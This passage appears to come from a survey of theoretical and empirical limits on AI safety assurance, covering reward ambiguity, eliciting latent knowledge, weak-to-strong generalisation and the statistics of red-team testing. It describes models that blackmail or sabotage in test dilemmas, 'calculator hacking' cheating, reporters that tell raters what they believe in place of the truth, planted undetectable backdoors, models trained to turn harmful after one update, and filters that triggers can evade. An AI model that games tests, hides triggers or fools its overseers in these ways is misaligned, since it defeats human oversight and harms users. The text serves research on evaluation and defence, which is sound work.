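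The learner can open the lock with this tool if it gets a photograph after each switch that shows, in some unknown code, whether all the switches so far are correct. It sets the first switch at random many times and labels each photograph with the setting it chose. The same setting is correct every time, so a program that predicts the labels also separates the photographs that follow a correct setting from those that follow a wrong one. The learner can then set the next switch in a similar way. Golowich and colleagues describe a general version of this method for worlds in which actions have no random effects.

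The construction blocks the method by redrawing the correct setting at random at every step and showing it only in coded form in the current photograph. Every fixed sequence of settings then leads to the same mixture of hidden states, so labelling photographs with earlier settings does not help. A learner that guesses gets all 30 settings right about once in a billion attempts.

Their first theorem relies on the noisy parity problem mentioned earlier, in which the learner must find a secret subset of bits from examples that say, unreliably, whether the subset contains an odd number of ones. A two-step version shows the idea. The hidden state is a random bit b. Each observation contains a random string and an answer about that string, which is correct 51% of the time. If b is 1, the answer is also flipped. (The observation includes an encrypted copy of b as well, so that someone who knows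 the secret subset can decode it.)

In the regression problem, a useful label contains information about b. If it reveals b completely, the learner can undo the flip and recover answers that are correct 51% of the time. An explorer has no such label. After correcting for its own action, it has two observations with the same b, and it can cancel b by adding the two answers. This also combines their errors, so the result is correct only 50.02% of the time.

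Golowich and colleagues assume that when the answers are correct with probability 1/2 + δ and δ is extremely small, the time needed to find the subset grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ. Precisely, they assume that for an n-bit problem with δ = 2^(−n/log log n), no algorithm runs in time 2^(cn/log log n) for any constant c. If exploration were as easy as regression, a method for answers that are correct 51% of the time would lead to one for answers that are correct 50.02% of the time, and repeating the step would handle even noisier answers. Each round would multiply the running time by only a modest factor, so after enough rounds the resulting algorithm would be faster than the assumption allows.

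The full proof uses more steps. For any fixed polynomial in the number of steps, actions, hidden states and bits needed to specify the decoder, it gives a family of worlds in which exploring takes longer than regression by at least that factor. (A technical condition also limits how many samples the explorer may use.)

### How close this comes to Impagliazzo and Rudich

The second theorem of Golowich and colleagues is closer to a black-box separation. The learner can run policies in the world and send prediction problems to a regression solver. It can read the program that the solver returns, but not the solver itself, and it must succeed with every solver that is accurate enough. The theorem is that any such learner needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate predictions, where "exponential" means 2 raised to some small power of the problem's size.

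The proof first assumes that a completely random function decodes observations into hidden states. A learner that has seen relatively few observations has no information about the hidden state behind a new one. It can't construct labels that correlate with the hidden states, so a constant is the best answer to almost any prediction problem it sends to the solver. A trivial program can give those answers, so the solver doesn't help the learner, and the learner can't explore without help.

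This resembles Impagliazzo and Rudich's use of a random oracle, and the argument so far only counts observations. Golowich and colleagues then replace the random function with a pseudorandom permutation, a scrambling function that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from a random one. This replacement gives the world a short description and an efficient best policy. It also makes the theorem depend on a cryptographic assumption, unlike the query bound for key agreement.

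The theorem does not rule out every form of supervised learning. Other algorithms succeed in these worlds with a stronger prediction tool, such as one that learns from pairs of observations taken at different times. Regression is enough if there is only one step, if actions have no random effects, or if someone supplies data that cover the important states.

The first theorem is broader in one way, because it compares running times and applies to any exploration method. But regression is also very slow in those worlds, and exploration might take no more than the square of regression's running time. The theorem also covers only learners that must reach every hidden state, not those that seek a particular reward.

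### Reward and safety

All these results concern how much reward a policy earns, so they imply safety only if the reward captures it. A reward for the right final answer gives full marks to the working in the earlier multiplication example, even though it contains mistakes that cancel out. The theorem about totals does not help, because a score for sound working is a different reward, not a more detailed view of the same one. Even when the two rewards match, the theorem guarantees only a policy with a high total, not a way to find which step was wrong.

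The guarantees also apply only to average reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best policy always earns 1, a policy within 0.01 of the best can earn nothing on one trajectory in a hundred. Reducing that gap to one in a million would take on the order of a trillion trajectories under the bounds that grow with 1/ε², before counting other factors.

With "→" for a proven replacement and "↛" for a proven obstacle, the results fit together as follows:

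- Per-step rewards → outcome rewards, by adding them up.
- Outcome rewards → comparisons, by checking which total is higher.
- Outcome rewards → per-step rewards, if stored data cover the states and actions that matter, if the learner can restart runs and compute advantages, or if a learner that explores faces a problem with low coverability.
- Outcome rewards ↛ per-step rewards for a learner that explores and knows only that the rewards have a simple form.
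- Comparisons → outcome rewards, if raters follow a known rule that reflects the size of the difference. The cost can grow exponentially with the range of rewards.
- A solver for reward-seeking reinforcement learning → a solver for regression.
- A solver for regression ↛ a solver for reinforcement learning, if secure pseudorandom permutations exist.

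## What human ratings cannot tell apart

Turning comparisons into rewards, or totals into per-step scores, cannot add information that the original feedback lacks. Suppose two models, one safe and one unsafe, receive identical feedback on every input the signal covers. A procedure that receives only this feedback gets the same data for both models, so if it accepts the safe one 99% of the time, it also accepts the unsafe one 99% of the time.

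The two models may behave differently on inputs that the signal doesn't cover, or give different answers that earn the same score. For example, a legal summary that cites an invented case looks as good as one that cites a real case to a rater who doesn't check the citations.

This feedback contains nothing to decode, unlike the scrambled observations in Golowich and colleagues' worlds, so unlimited computing power does not help. More ratings of the same kind help only if the models get different feedback on some rare inputs that the raters have not yet seen.

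A training procedure may still produce the safe model for a reason unrelated to the feedback, for example because that model is simpler. Any guarantee then depends on that reason.

### Rewards that fit the same feedback

Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if it doesn't affect what we use the function for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible after infinite feedback, and when the choice among them matters. Let f(R) be the feedback that a reward function R produces, and g(R) what we want to compute from R, such as the best policy. The feedback is sufficient if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. To prove that it is insufficient, we need only find two with the same f and different g.

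Suppose two reward functions for a delivery robot are identical, except that one adds five points when the robot enters a corridor and subtracts them when it leaves. If every delivery starts and ends outside the corridor, both functions give each delivery the same total. Nobody can tell from ratings of whole deliveries which function is correct, but both favour the same routes.

A medical example is less benign. Treatment A always leaves the patient with mild pain, while treatment B cures half of all patients and kills the other half. Raters compare individual outcomes and always prefer a cure to pain and pain to death. Two reward functions fit all their choices:

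| | Cure | Mild pain | Death | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second reward function | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first function recommends treatment A and the second recommends treatment B. The feedback would be more informative if the raters made mistakes that followed the Bradley–Terry model. They would then prefer pain to death 71% of the time if the first function were correct, and 52% of the time if the second were. We could also ask them to compare the two treatments, including their risks.

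Demonstrations leave a different ambiguity, about rewards in new environments. Suppose an expert driver takes a mountain road that is icy half the time, without knowing its condition in advance. The choice depends only on the road's average reward, which is 1 whether a clear road is worth 4 and an icy one −2, or the other way round. In a town where the road is always icy, the first reward function values it at −2 and the second at 4. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any action whose effects differ between the training environment and the new one, and any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The theorem requires rewards that depend on where an action leads.

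Comparing individual journeys would settle the question about ice. But comparisons still reveal nothing about events that can't happen in the training environment.

### When nobody knows how rational people are

All these results assume that we know how a person's preferences lead to their choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation still has to work out both R and p.

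Any reward function R is consistent with a person's observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and simply produces that behaviour. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and misjudge the odds, or they may want to be poor and plan so badly that they usually do the opposite of what would achieve it.

Without further assumptions, the observer can't even act cautiously. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. Pressing the wrong one loses 2 compared with pressing the right one. An observer who can't tell them apart can do no better than toss a coin, which loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use the general theorem that, whatever the observer does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

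Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. This favours the wrong explanations. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

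- The person wants nothing, and the planner is a list of what they do.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible explanation has to include more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what the person will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes it longer than the absurd explanations, but they state this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Their argument also assumes a programming language that can express simple operations briefly, since a contrived language could make any explanation short.

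Their point about opposite preferences does not depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits a person's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite of R but plans as p would for R. The two minus signs add very little to the program's length, and no further observation of behaviour can favour either pair.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, that can't be learned from behaviour alone. Ratings are behaviour too, so a training procedure needs some assumption about raters' mistakes to tell whether a high rating means that an answer is good or that it appeals to a bias.

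### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

The same ambiguity arises when raters are perfectly rational but can't see everything. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a given plan is carried out. The system then looks for plans whose predicted video people like. Some of these plans might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake.

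To predict the fake image correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in its internal calculations. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which turns the predictor's information into an answer people can understand, but they might get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

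| What happens | What the video shows | Rater's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | A photograph with visible tape | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

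If the developers train only on the first three cases, where people can check the answer, both reporters get full marks. Adding the fourth case makes things worse because the rater's label for it is wrong, so the human simulator gets four out of four and the direct translator only three.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, however likely that situation is, so they do not claim that training would produce the human simulator. Their argument is informal and does not precisely define what a predictor "knows". But one step is exact: if two reporters receive equal marks, the marks alone cannot determine which one training produces.

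### Ways to break the tie

One response is to use more capable raters. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other raters, and then label the result. If the camera has 100 flaws that people could find, the operator knows which one they exploited, while an observer might not think to check it. Training on the operator's labels penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that imitates a person who checks all 100 flaws. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

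AI assistants could teach the raters that physics, perhaps through debate. Christiano and colleagues reply that even if the assistants are honest, training a predictor may produce knowledge with fewer resources than any process that explains it to people. Each improvement in the raters moves some attacks from the last row of the table to the third. That could be enough for a particular system, but it gives no guarantee for a system whose plans the improved raters cannot follow.

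Developers could also include the predictor's internal activations in the training signal. The first and last rows have the same video but different activations, so their data would no longer match and the indistinguishability argument wouldn't apply. For example, the developers could reward reporters whose answers change when the activations do. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which review 197 proposals, describe how this rule could fail. A reporter could use the activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would consider possible, so its answers would change with the activations regardless of which story was true.

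The remaining option is to assume something about how training generalises. For instance, the direct translator might be easier to learn because the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) sets up a mathematical framework for such assumptions. It models what the developer wants as a large family of measurable requirements and studies how many of them a learner must observe to do well on the rest. Its guarantees depend on how the observed requirements relate to the unobserved ones.

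Such assumptions are hard to test on the tasks where they matter most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task whose results they can't evaluate. Experimenters therefore choose tasks with known answers and withhold those answers during training.

### Evidence from weak labels and easy cases

In an encouraging 2023 result, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. A model that perfectly imitated its supervisor would have copied all the supervisor's mistakes, so training does not always favour the equivalent of the human simulator.

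*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no outside labels and instead searches for answers that the model judges consistent with one another. On a task where people were right 60% of the time, this method reached 80%, matching training on correct labels. It failed when the correct answer depended on a personal preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no reason to connect with quality.

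Systematic mistakes are harder to overcome. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in a simplified mathematical model that the student improves until it reaches a limit set by its supervisor's bias. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students with weak supervisors still trail those trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the test data differ from the training data.

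In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the human simulator. They gave language models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy, including methods that read the model's activations. Adding extra punctuation instead usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. The researchers could detect these failures only because they had the correct answers. They used Llama 3.1 models, which are much weaker than today's best, and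 did not test methods that retrain the whole model.

Results on training with easy examples conflict. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them, then split each dataset into ten difficulty levels. Models trained on one level improved mainly on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and some models ended up worse than before training. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems helped with larger ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the only method Kordi and colleagues used.

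Neither experiment measures how well training carries over from cases that people can check to cases that they can't, because a question that people can't check may be easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between what people find difficult and what models find difficult.

### Same test score, different audit

Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem while training their own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three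 times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. With 1/28 as much data, this model scored equally well on the test and better on the audits, so the test scores alone gave no reason to prefer it.

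The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%. They suspect that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps a model apply them in other situations, but don't fully understand why the method works.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases like the test makes the test less useful for detecting problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail on the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The audits revealed differences that the test did not because the audits covered more kinds of situation. They still covered only a finite number, and the researchers cannot rule out harmful behaviour in the rest.

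## What testing by outputs alone can certify

An audit covers only some of the situations a model will encounter, but tests on randomly chosen prompts can still put an upper bound on how often it fails. The tightness of that bound depends mainly on the number of tests.

### Three million clean tests

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts users will send, and we test it on n prompts picked independently from that same mix. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, we need this probability to be at most 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, we need about 3/p tests with no failures.

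Certifying that a model gives dangerous instructions on fewer than one in a million requests takes about three million tests without a failure. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983, and applies it to AI benchmarks. A failure rate of one in a million can still matter, because ten million requests would produce about ten failures.

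| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed | Failures in ten million uses at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 10 |

The 95% is the chance that the tests would catch a model with this failure rate. The chance that a model that passes is safe is a different number, because it also depends on how likely we thought the model was to be safe before testing.

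A model has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If it fails on average once in two million prompts, it has a 22% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. At one failure in ten million, the chance is 74%. If one test fails, we need about 4.7 million tests in total to exclude the target rate.

Public benchmarks are far smaller than this. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass AdvBench 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

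A clean run on AdvBench is still good evidence about common failures. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A clean run lowers the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

These figures depend on the tests being independent. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others too. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones.

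The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader overlooks half of them, three million clean tests rule out only failure rates of two in a million or higher.

### Choosing the questions

Choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers doesn't improve on random testing if the failures could be anywhere. Suppose we mark each possible input independently with probability one in a million, and the model fails on exactly the marked inputs. Until the tester finds a marked input, all the answers are correct and give no clue about where the marks are. Each new query therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure, however the tester picks it.

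This is the same kind of argument that Baker, Gill and Solovay used, and it holds however much computing power the tester has.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that even very simple programs can hide failures in random places. They compare a program that never fails with one that fails on a block of consecutive inputs, starting at a random point. The second program only has to check whether its input lies between two numbers. If inputs are 100 bits long and the block contains 1,001 of them, a tester who makes 10²⁶ queries has less than a 10% chance of hitting the block.

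If inputs arrive at random, almost no one will see these failures. They matter if someone searches for them, or if a deployment uses the part of the input space where they occur.

Other classes of program are easy to certify. Suppose we know that a program fails exactly when a fixed but unknown set of its input bits contains an odd number of ones. If the set is empty, the program never fails. Otherwise it fails on exactly half of all inputs, so its chance of passing 20 random tests is less than one in a million. Random testing also works for low-degree polynomials over a large finite field, because two different ones agree on few inputs.

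But the tester has to know that the program belongs to such a class. The linearity test used in self-correction can show that a program agrees with a linear function on most inputs, but the program may still be wrong on the rest. Nobody has identified a comparable rule for the failures of language models.

### Failures that leave clues

In practice, failures are rarely scattered at random. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on school maths problems, using templates with variable names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions. On a problem about golf balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

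They used this pattern to reduce the number of queries needed. Their method tests a value more often if it has caused failures, then gives each failure on that value less weight to compensate. For example, if a value normally appears in one problem in 50 but the tester uses it in half of the tests, each failure there counts as 1/25 of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer queries than random testing for the same precision. This matters because random testing needs some ten million queries to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%.

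The method learns from failures, so it samples at random until it finds one. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The method can therefore use few samples to estimate how often a known problem occurs, but it can't show with so few that there is no problem.

Near misses can also provide clues about rare behavior. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method sends a batch of prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, and tries variations on them, raising the required length each round. If each round keeps the top tenth, the prompts that remain after three rounds represent about the top one in 1,000 of the original distribution.

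As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate some of these rates. However, the prompts were artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The approach also depends on a gradual path from mild cases to severe ones, which does not exist for a model that behaves perfectly until it receives one particular input.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, but producing the unsafe version requires access to the model's activations.

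Skilled human red-teamers can draw on experience with other models. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but appears to succeed against only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous rather than acceptable fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

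A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a red-teaming campaign informative. If a campaign succeeded against 90% of dangerous models but also appeared to succeed against 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would lower the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. To interpret a failed campaign, a laboratory has to know how the same campaign performs against models it already understands. It must also count the whole campaign as one trial, even if the red-teamer sent a hundred prompts, because each prompt depended on the answers to earlier ones.

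Each method's advantage depends on an assumption about where failures are likely to be and disappears if that assumption is wrong, so these methods don't contradict the query bound.

### When use differs from testing

A test result applies to the mix of prompts in the test. In one of Srivastava's examples, a company tests a self-driving car on data with hardly any snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region every day. The company may have measured the average failure rate in its data correctly and still know almost nothing about this customer's risk.

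*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that behave exactly like a safe model except on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up at most a fraction ε of the inputs in testing but at least a fraction δ of the inputs in deployment. The loss gap L, from 0 to 1, is how much worse the average result is on triggers.

The first theorem concerns a passive tester, who draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. If mε is at most 1/6, any estimate of the risk in use has an expected error of at least (5/24)δL for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe.

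For example, suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs and 10% of inputs in use, and always cause a failure. With 100,000 tests, the tester has a 90% chance of seeing no trigger. The tester then can't tell whether the failure rate in use is 0% or 10%. A guess of 5% is off by five percentage points either way, and any other guess is further off in one of the two cases.

The proof is correct, and the simple argument above doubles its constant. In the example, the argument raises the published lower bound on the expected error from 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

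The theorem about adaptive testers is much weaker than the version in an abstract that Srivastava posted with the paper. The abstract gives the minimum error as δL/16, but the theorem proves only 7/32 × εL, and only if mε is at most 1/8. In the example, this makes the minimum error about 0.2 in a million instead of several percentage points.

This is because the proof places triggers at random, so on average they make up the same share of inputs in use as in testing. The unsafe model is therefore only slightly worse than the safe one.

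The adaptive theorem also holds only if the inputs in use are spread over far more possibilities than the tester can query. If every user sent the same prompt, the tester could send that prompt once and know the answer. The theorem's statement omits this condition, although the posted abstract mentions it.

Srivastava constructs worst cases and states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The car example shows that a gap between testing and use can arise without sabotage, but whether a particular model has such a gap depends on that model and its users.

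There is some evidence that public benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with about 9,000 real conversations and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to what users wrote. However, the benchmarks were meant to resemble real attacks, and this comparison does not show that they differ from those.

### Testing on real conversations

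The most direct remedy is to take test prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes everything after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real traffic and compares the rates of misbehaviour.

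Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts were right about the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where they could be compared with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had used before, the forecasts were right about the direction 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts.

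For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. The largest error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently.

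Real prompts make the tests more relevant, but they do not reduce the number needed. The researchers set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000. A rate of one in a million is about 30 times lower. The data excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to them.

Another approach is to extrapolate from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test prompt is to produce a certain behaviour and uses the highest probabilities to predict the worst case among many more prompts. The prediction accounts for a larger number of users, but not for users who ask different kinds of questions or attackers who adapt to the model.

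If a model serves many groups of users, the number of tests needed depends on how much their prompts overlap. Wu and colleagues show that when 1,000 groups share no prompts, estimating the failure rate for every group takes on the order of 1,000 times as many tests as for one. When the groups overlap, the tester can reuse each result and weight it by how often each group would send that prompt. If each group uses half of a shared pool of prompts, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 7 for 1,000 groups.

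To reuse results this way, the tester needs to know what each group sends. Overlap between known groups does not help with a group nobody has thought of.

### The same outputs before an update

Even testing a model on every possible input would show only how it behaves now. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs on every input and still behave differently after the same training update.

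A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. Weights 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights 1 and 6. We train both versions for one step on a single example, in which the input 1 should give 5. The usual method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the other. With a step size of 0.1, the weights 2 and 3 become 1.7 and 2.8, and the model multiplies by 4.76. The weights 1 and 6 become 0.4 and 5.9, and the model multiplies by only 2.36.

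Large networks have many more ways to rearrange their weights without changing their outputs. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some arrangement passes every output test but gives a chosen forbidden answer after one step of training on a given dataset, even a harmless one. The number of forbidden answers concealed this way can grow in proportion to the network's number of hidden parameters.

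Under this strict definition, a model counts as robust only if no single training step, however large, leads to a forbidden answer. The main point does not depend on that strictness, since the two versions of the small model already differ after an ordinary step.

The researchers then trained language models to behave well before an update and badly after it. The update was one training step on 32 everyday instructions. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. "Fragile" means the model had this training.

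| Model | Safe replies to AdvBench requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the update | 98% | 59% | 0% |
| Original, after the update | 97% | 58% | 0% |
| Fragile, before the update | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Fragile, after the update | 9% | 6% | 100% |
| Fragile, after an update on a different set of instructions (Dolly) | 22% | 53% | 100% |
| Fragile, after an update on maths problems | 92% | 55% | 0% |

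The private facts concerned invented authors. Results for a second model, Mistral 7B, were broadly similar. The effect was weak after an update on maths problems, which were very different from the data in the special training. It disappeared with a step size ten times smaller. In that case, the fragile models already did badly on the tests before the update, and the update hardly changed their behaviour.

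In another experiment, the team trained models to reveal random strings only after an update. The number of strings a model could hide rose roughly in line with the number of weights the training could change.

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They also acknowledge that, unlike the models in the theorem, their fragile language models are not identical in output to safe ones, so thorough enough testing might tell them apart. They reply that a developer could add any fixed set of tests to the training data, and the model would pass those too.

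A tester can retest the model after every update. This works if one company controls the updates and releases each version only after it passes. If customers can train the model on their own data, nobody can test all the versions in advance. A result from output tests therefore applies only to the weights that were tested.

### Results that assume cryptography

When triggers occur at random, a failure that is rare in testing is also rare in use. Cryptography can make failures more common in use than in testing, because someone who holds a secret may be able to cause failures that a tester has practically no chance of finding.

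Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved a well-known result of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). If secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no efficient tester can detect from the model's outputs. Cryptographers can build such signatures from one-way permutations. A buyer may still be able to neutralise the trigger without detecting it, as with the fraud detector discussed earlier.

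Srivastava instead assumes trapdoor functions, and concludes that every input in use can cause unsafe behaviour while an efficient tester has almost no chance of seeing any of them. The proof has a gap, because it only argues that each of several possible testing strategies fails. A complete proof would turn any successful tester into a method of breaking the trapdoor function, as in the reductions described earlier. The definition of a trapdoor function requires only that it be hard to invert on random inputs, so it does not by itself rule out a few special inputs that a tester could guess.

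Developers often put a smaller, faster model in front of a large one to block harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such filters can't work for every model:

- If time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. (A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes at least a set amount of time to solve.)
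- If one-way functions exist, there are models for which no polynomial-time filter can do this, provided that the attacker and the model share a secret.
- If public-key encryption exists, the same is true even when the attacker has only public information about the model.
- If time-lock puzzles exist, there are also kinds of harm that no efficient filter can recognise in a model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

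These theorems show that some models defeat every filter of a given kind, but not that all models do. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe therefore goes further than the theorems do. They concede that the models they construct may be contrived, but answer that contrived attacks have become real before, citing a 2016 theft of over $60 million that exploited a flaw once seen as theoretical.

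The first theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and might as well use it in place of the untrusted model.

### If a cryptographic assumption fails

The results on filters and planted triggers rely on some problems being hard to compute, while the query bounds and the theorem about updates do not. Two developments in 2026 weakened the case for cryptographic assumptions.

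In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, grows exponentially with n. A separate refutation by Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives a method whose number of steps grows more slowly. Growth slower than exponential can still be faster than any polynomial, as with 2^√n, which is about 10³⁰ when n is 10,000. One-way functions may still exist, because they only have to resist polynomial-time attacks.

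The refutation has more effect on the required key size. Guan and colleagues mention that it leads to a subexponential-time attack on the elliptic-curve problem behind a common version of Diffie–Hellman. They give such results as a reason to prefer oversight protocols that need no cryptography, such as their own, which rewinds the prover.

Theorems that assume a specific running time need checking one by one. One is Golowich and colleagues' result on exploration, which assumes that a noisy parity problem takes almost exponential time. Time-lock puzzles also rely on a specific amount of work that no solver can avoid. The original construction uses the product of two large primes, and anyone who could factor it could solve the puzzle early.

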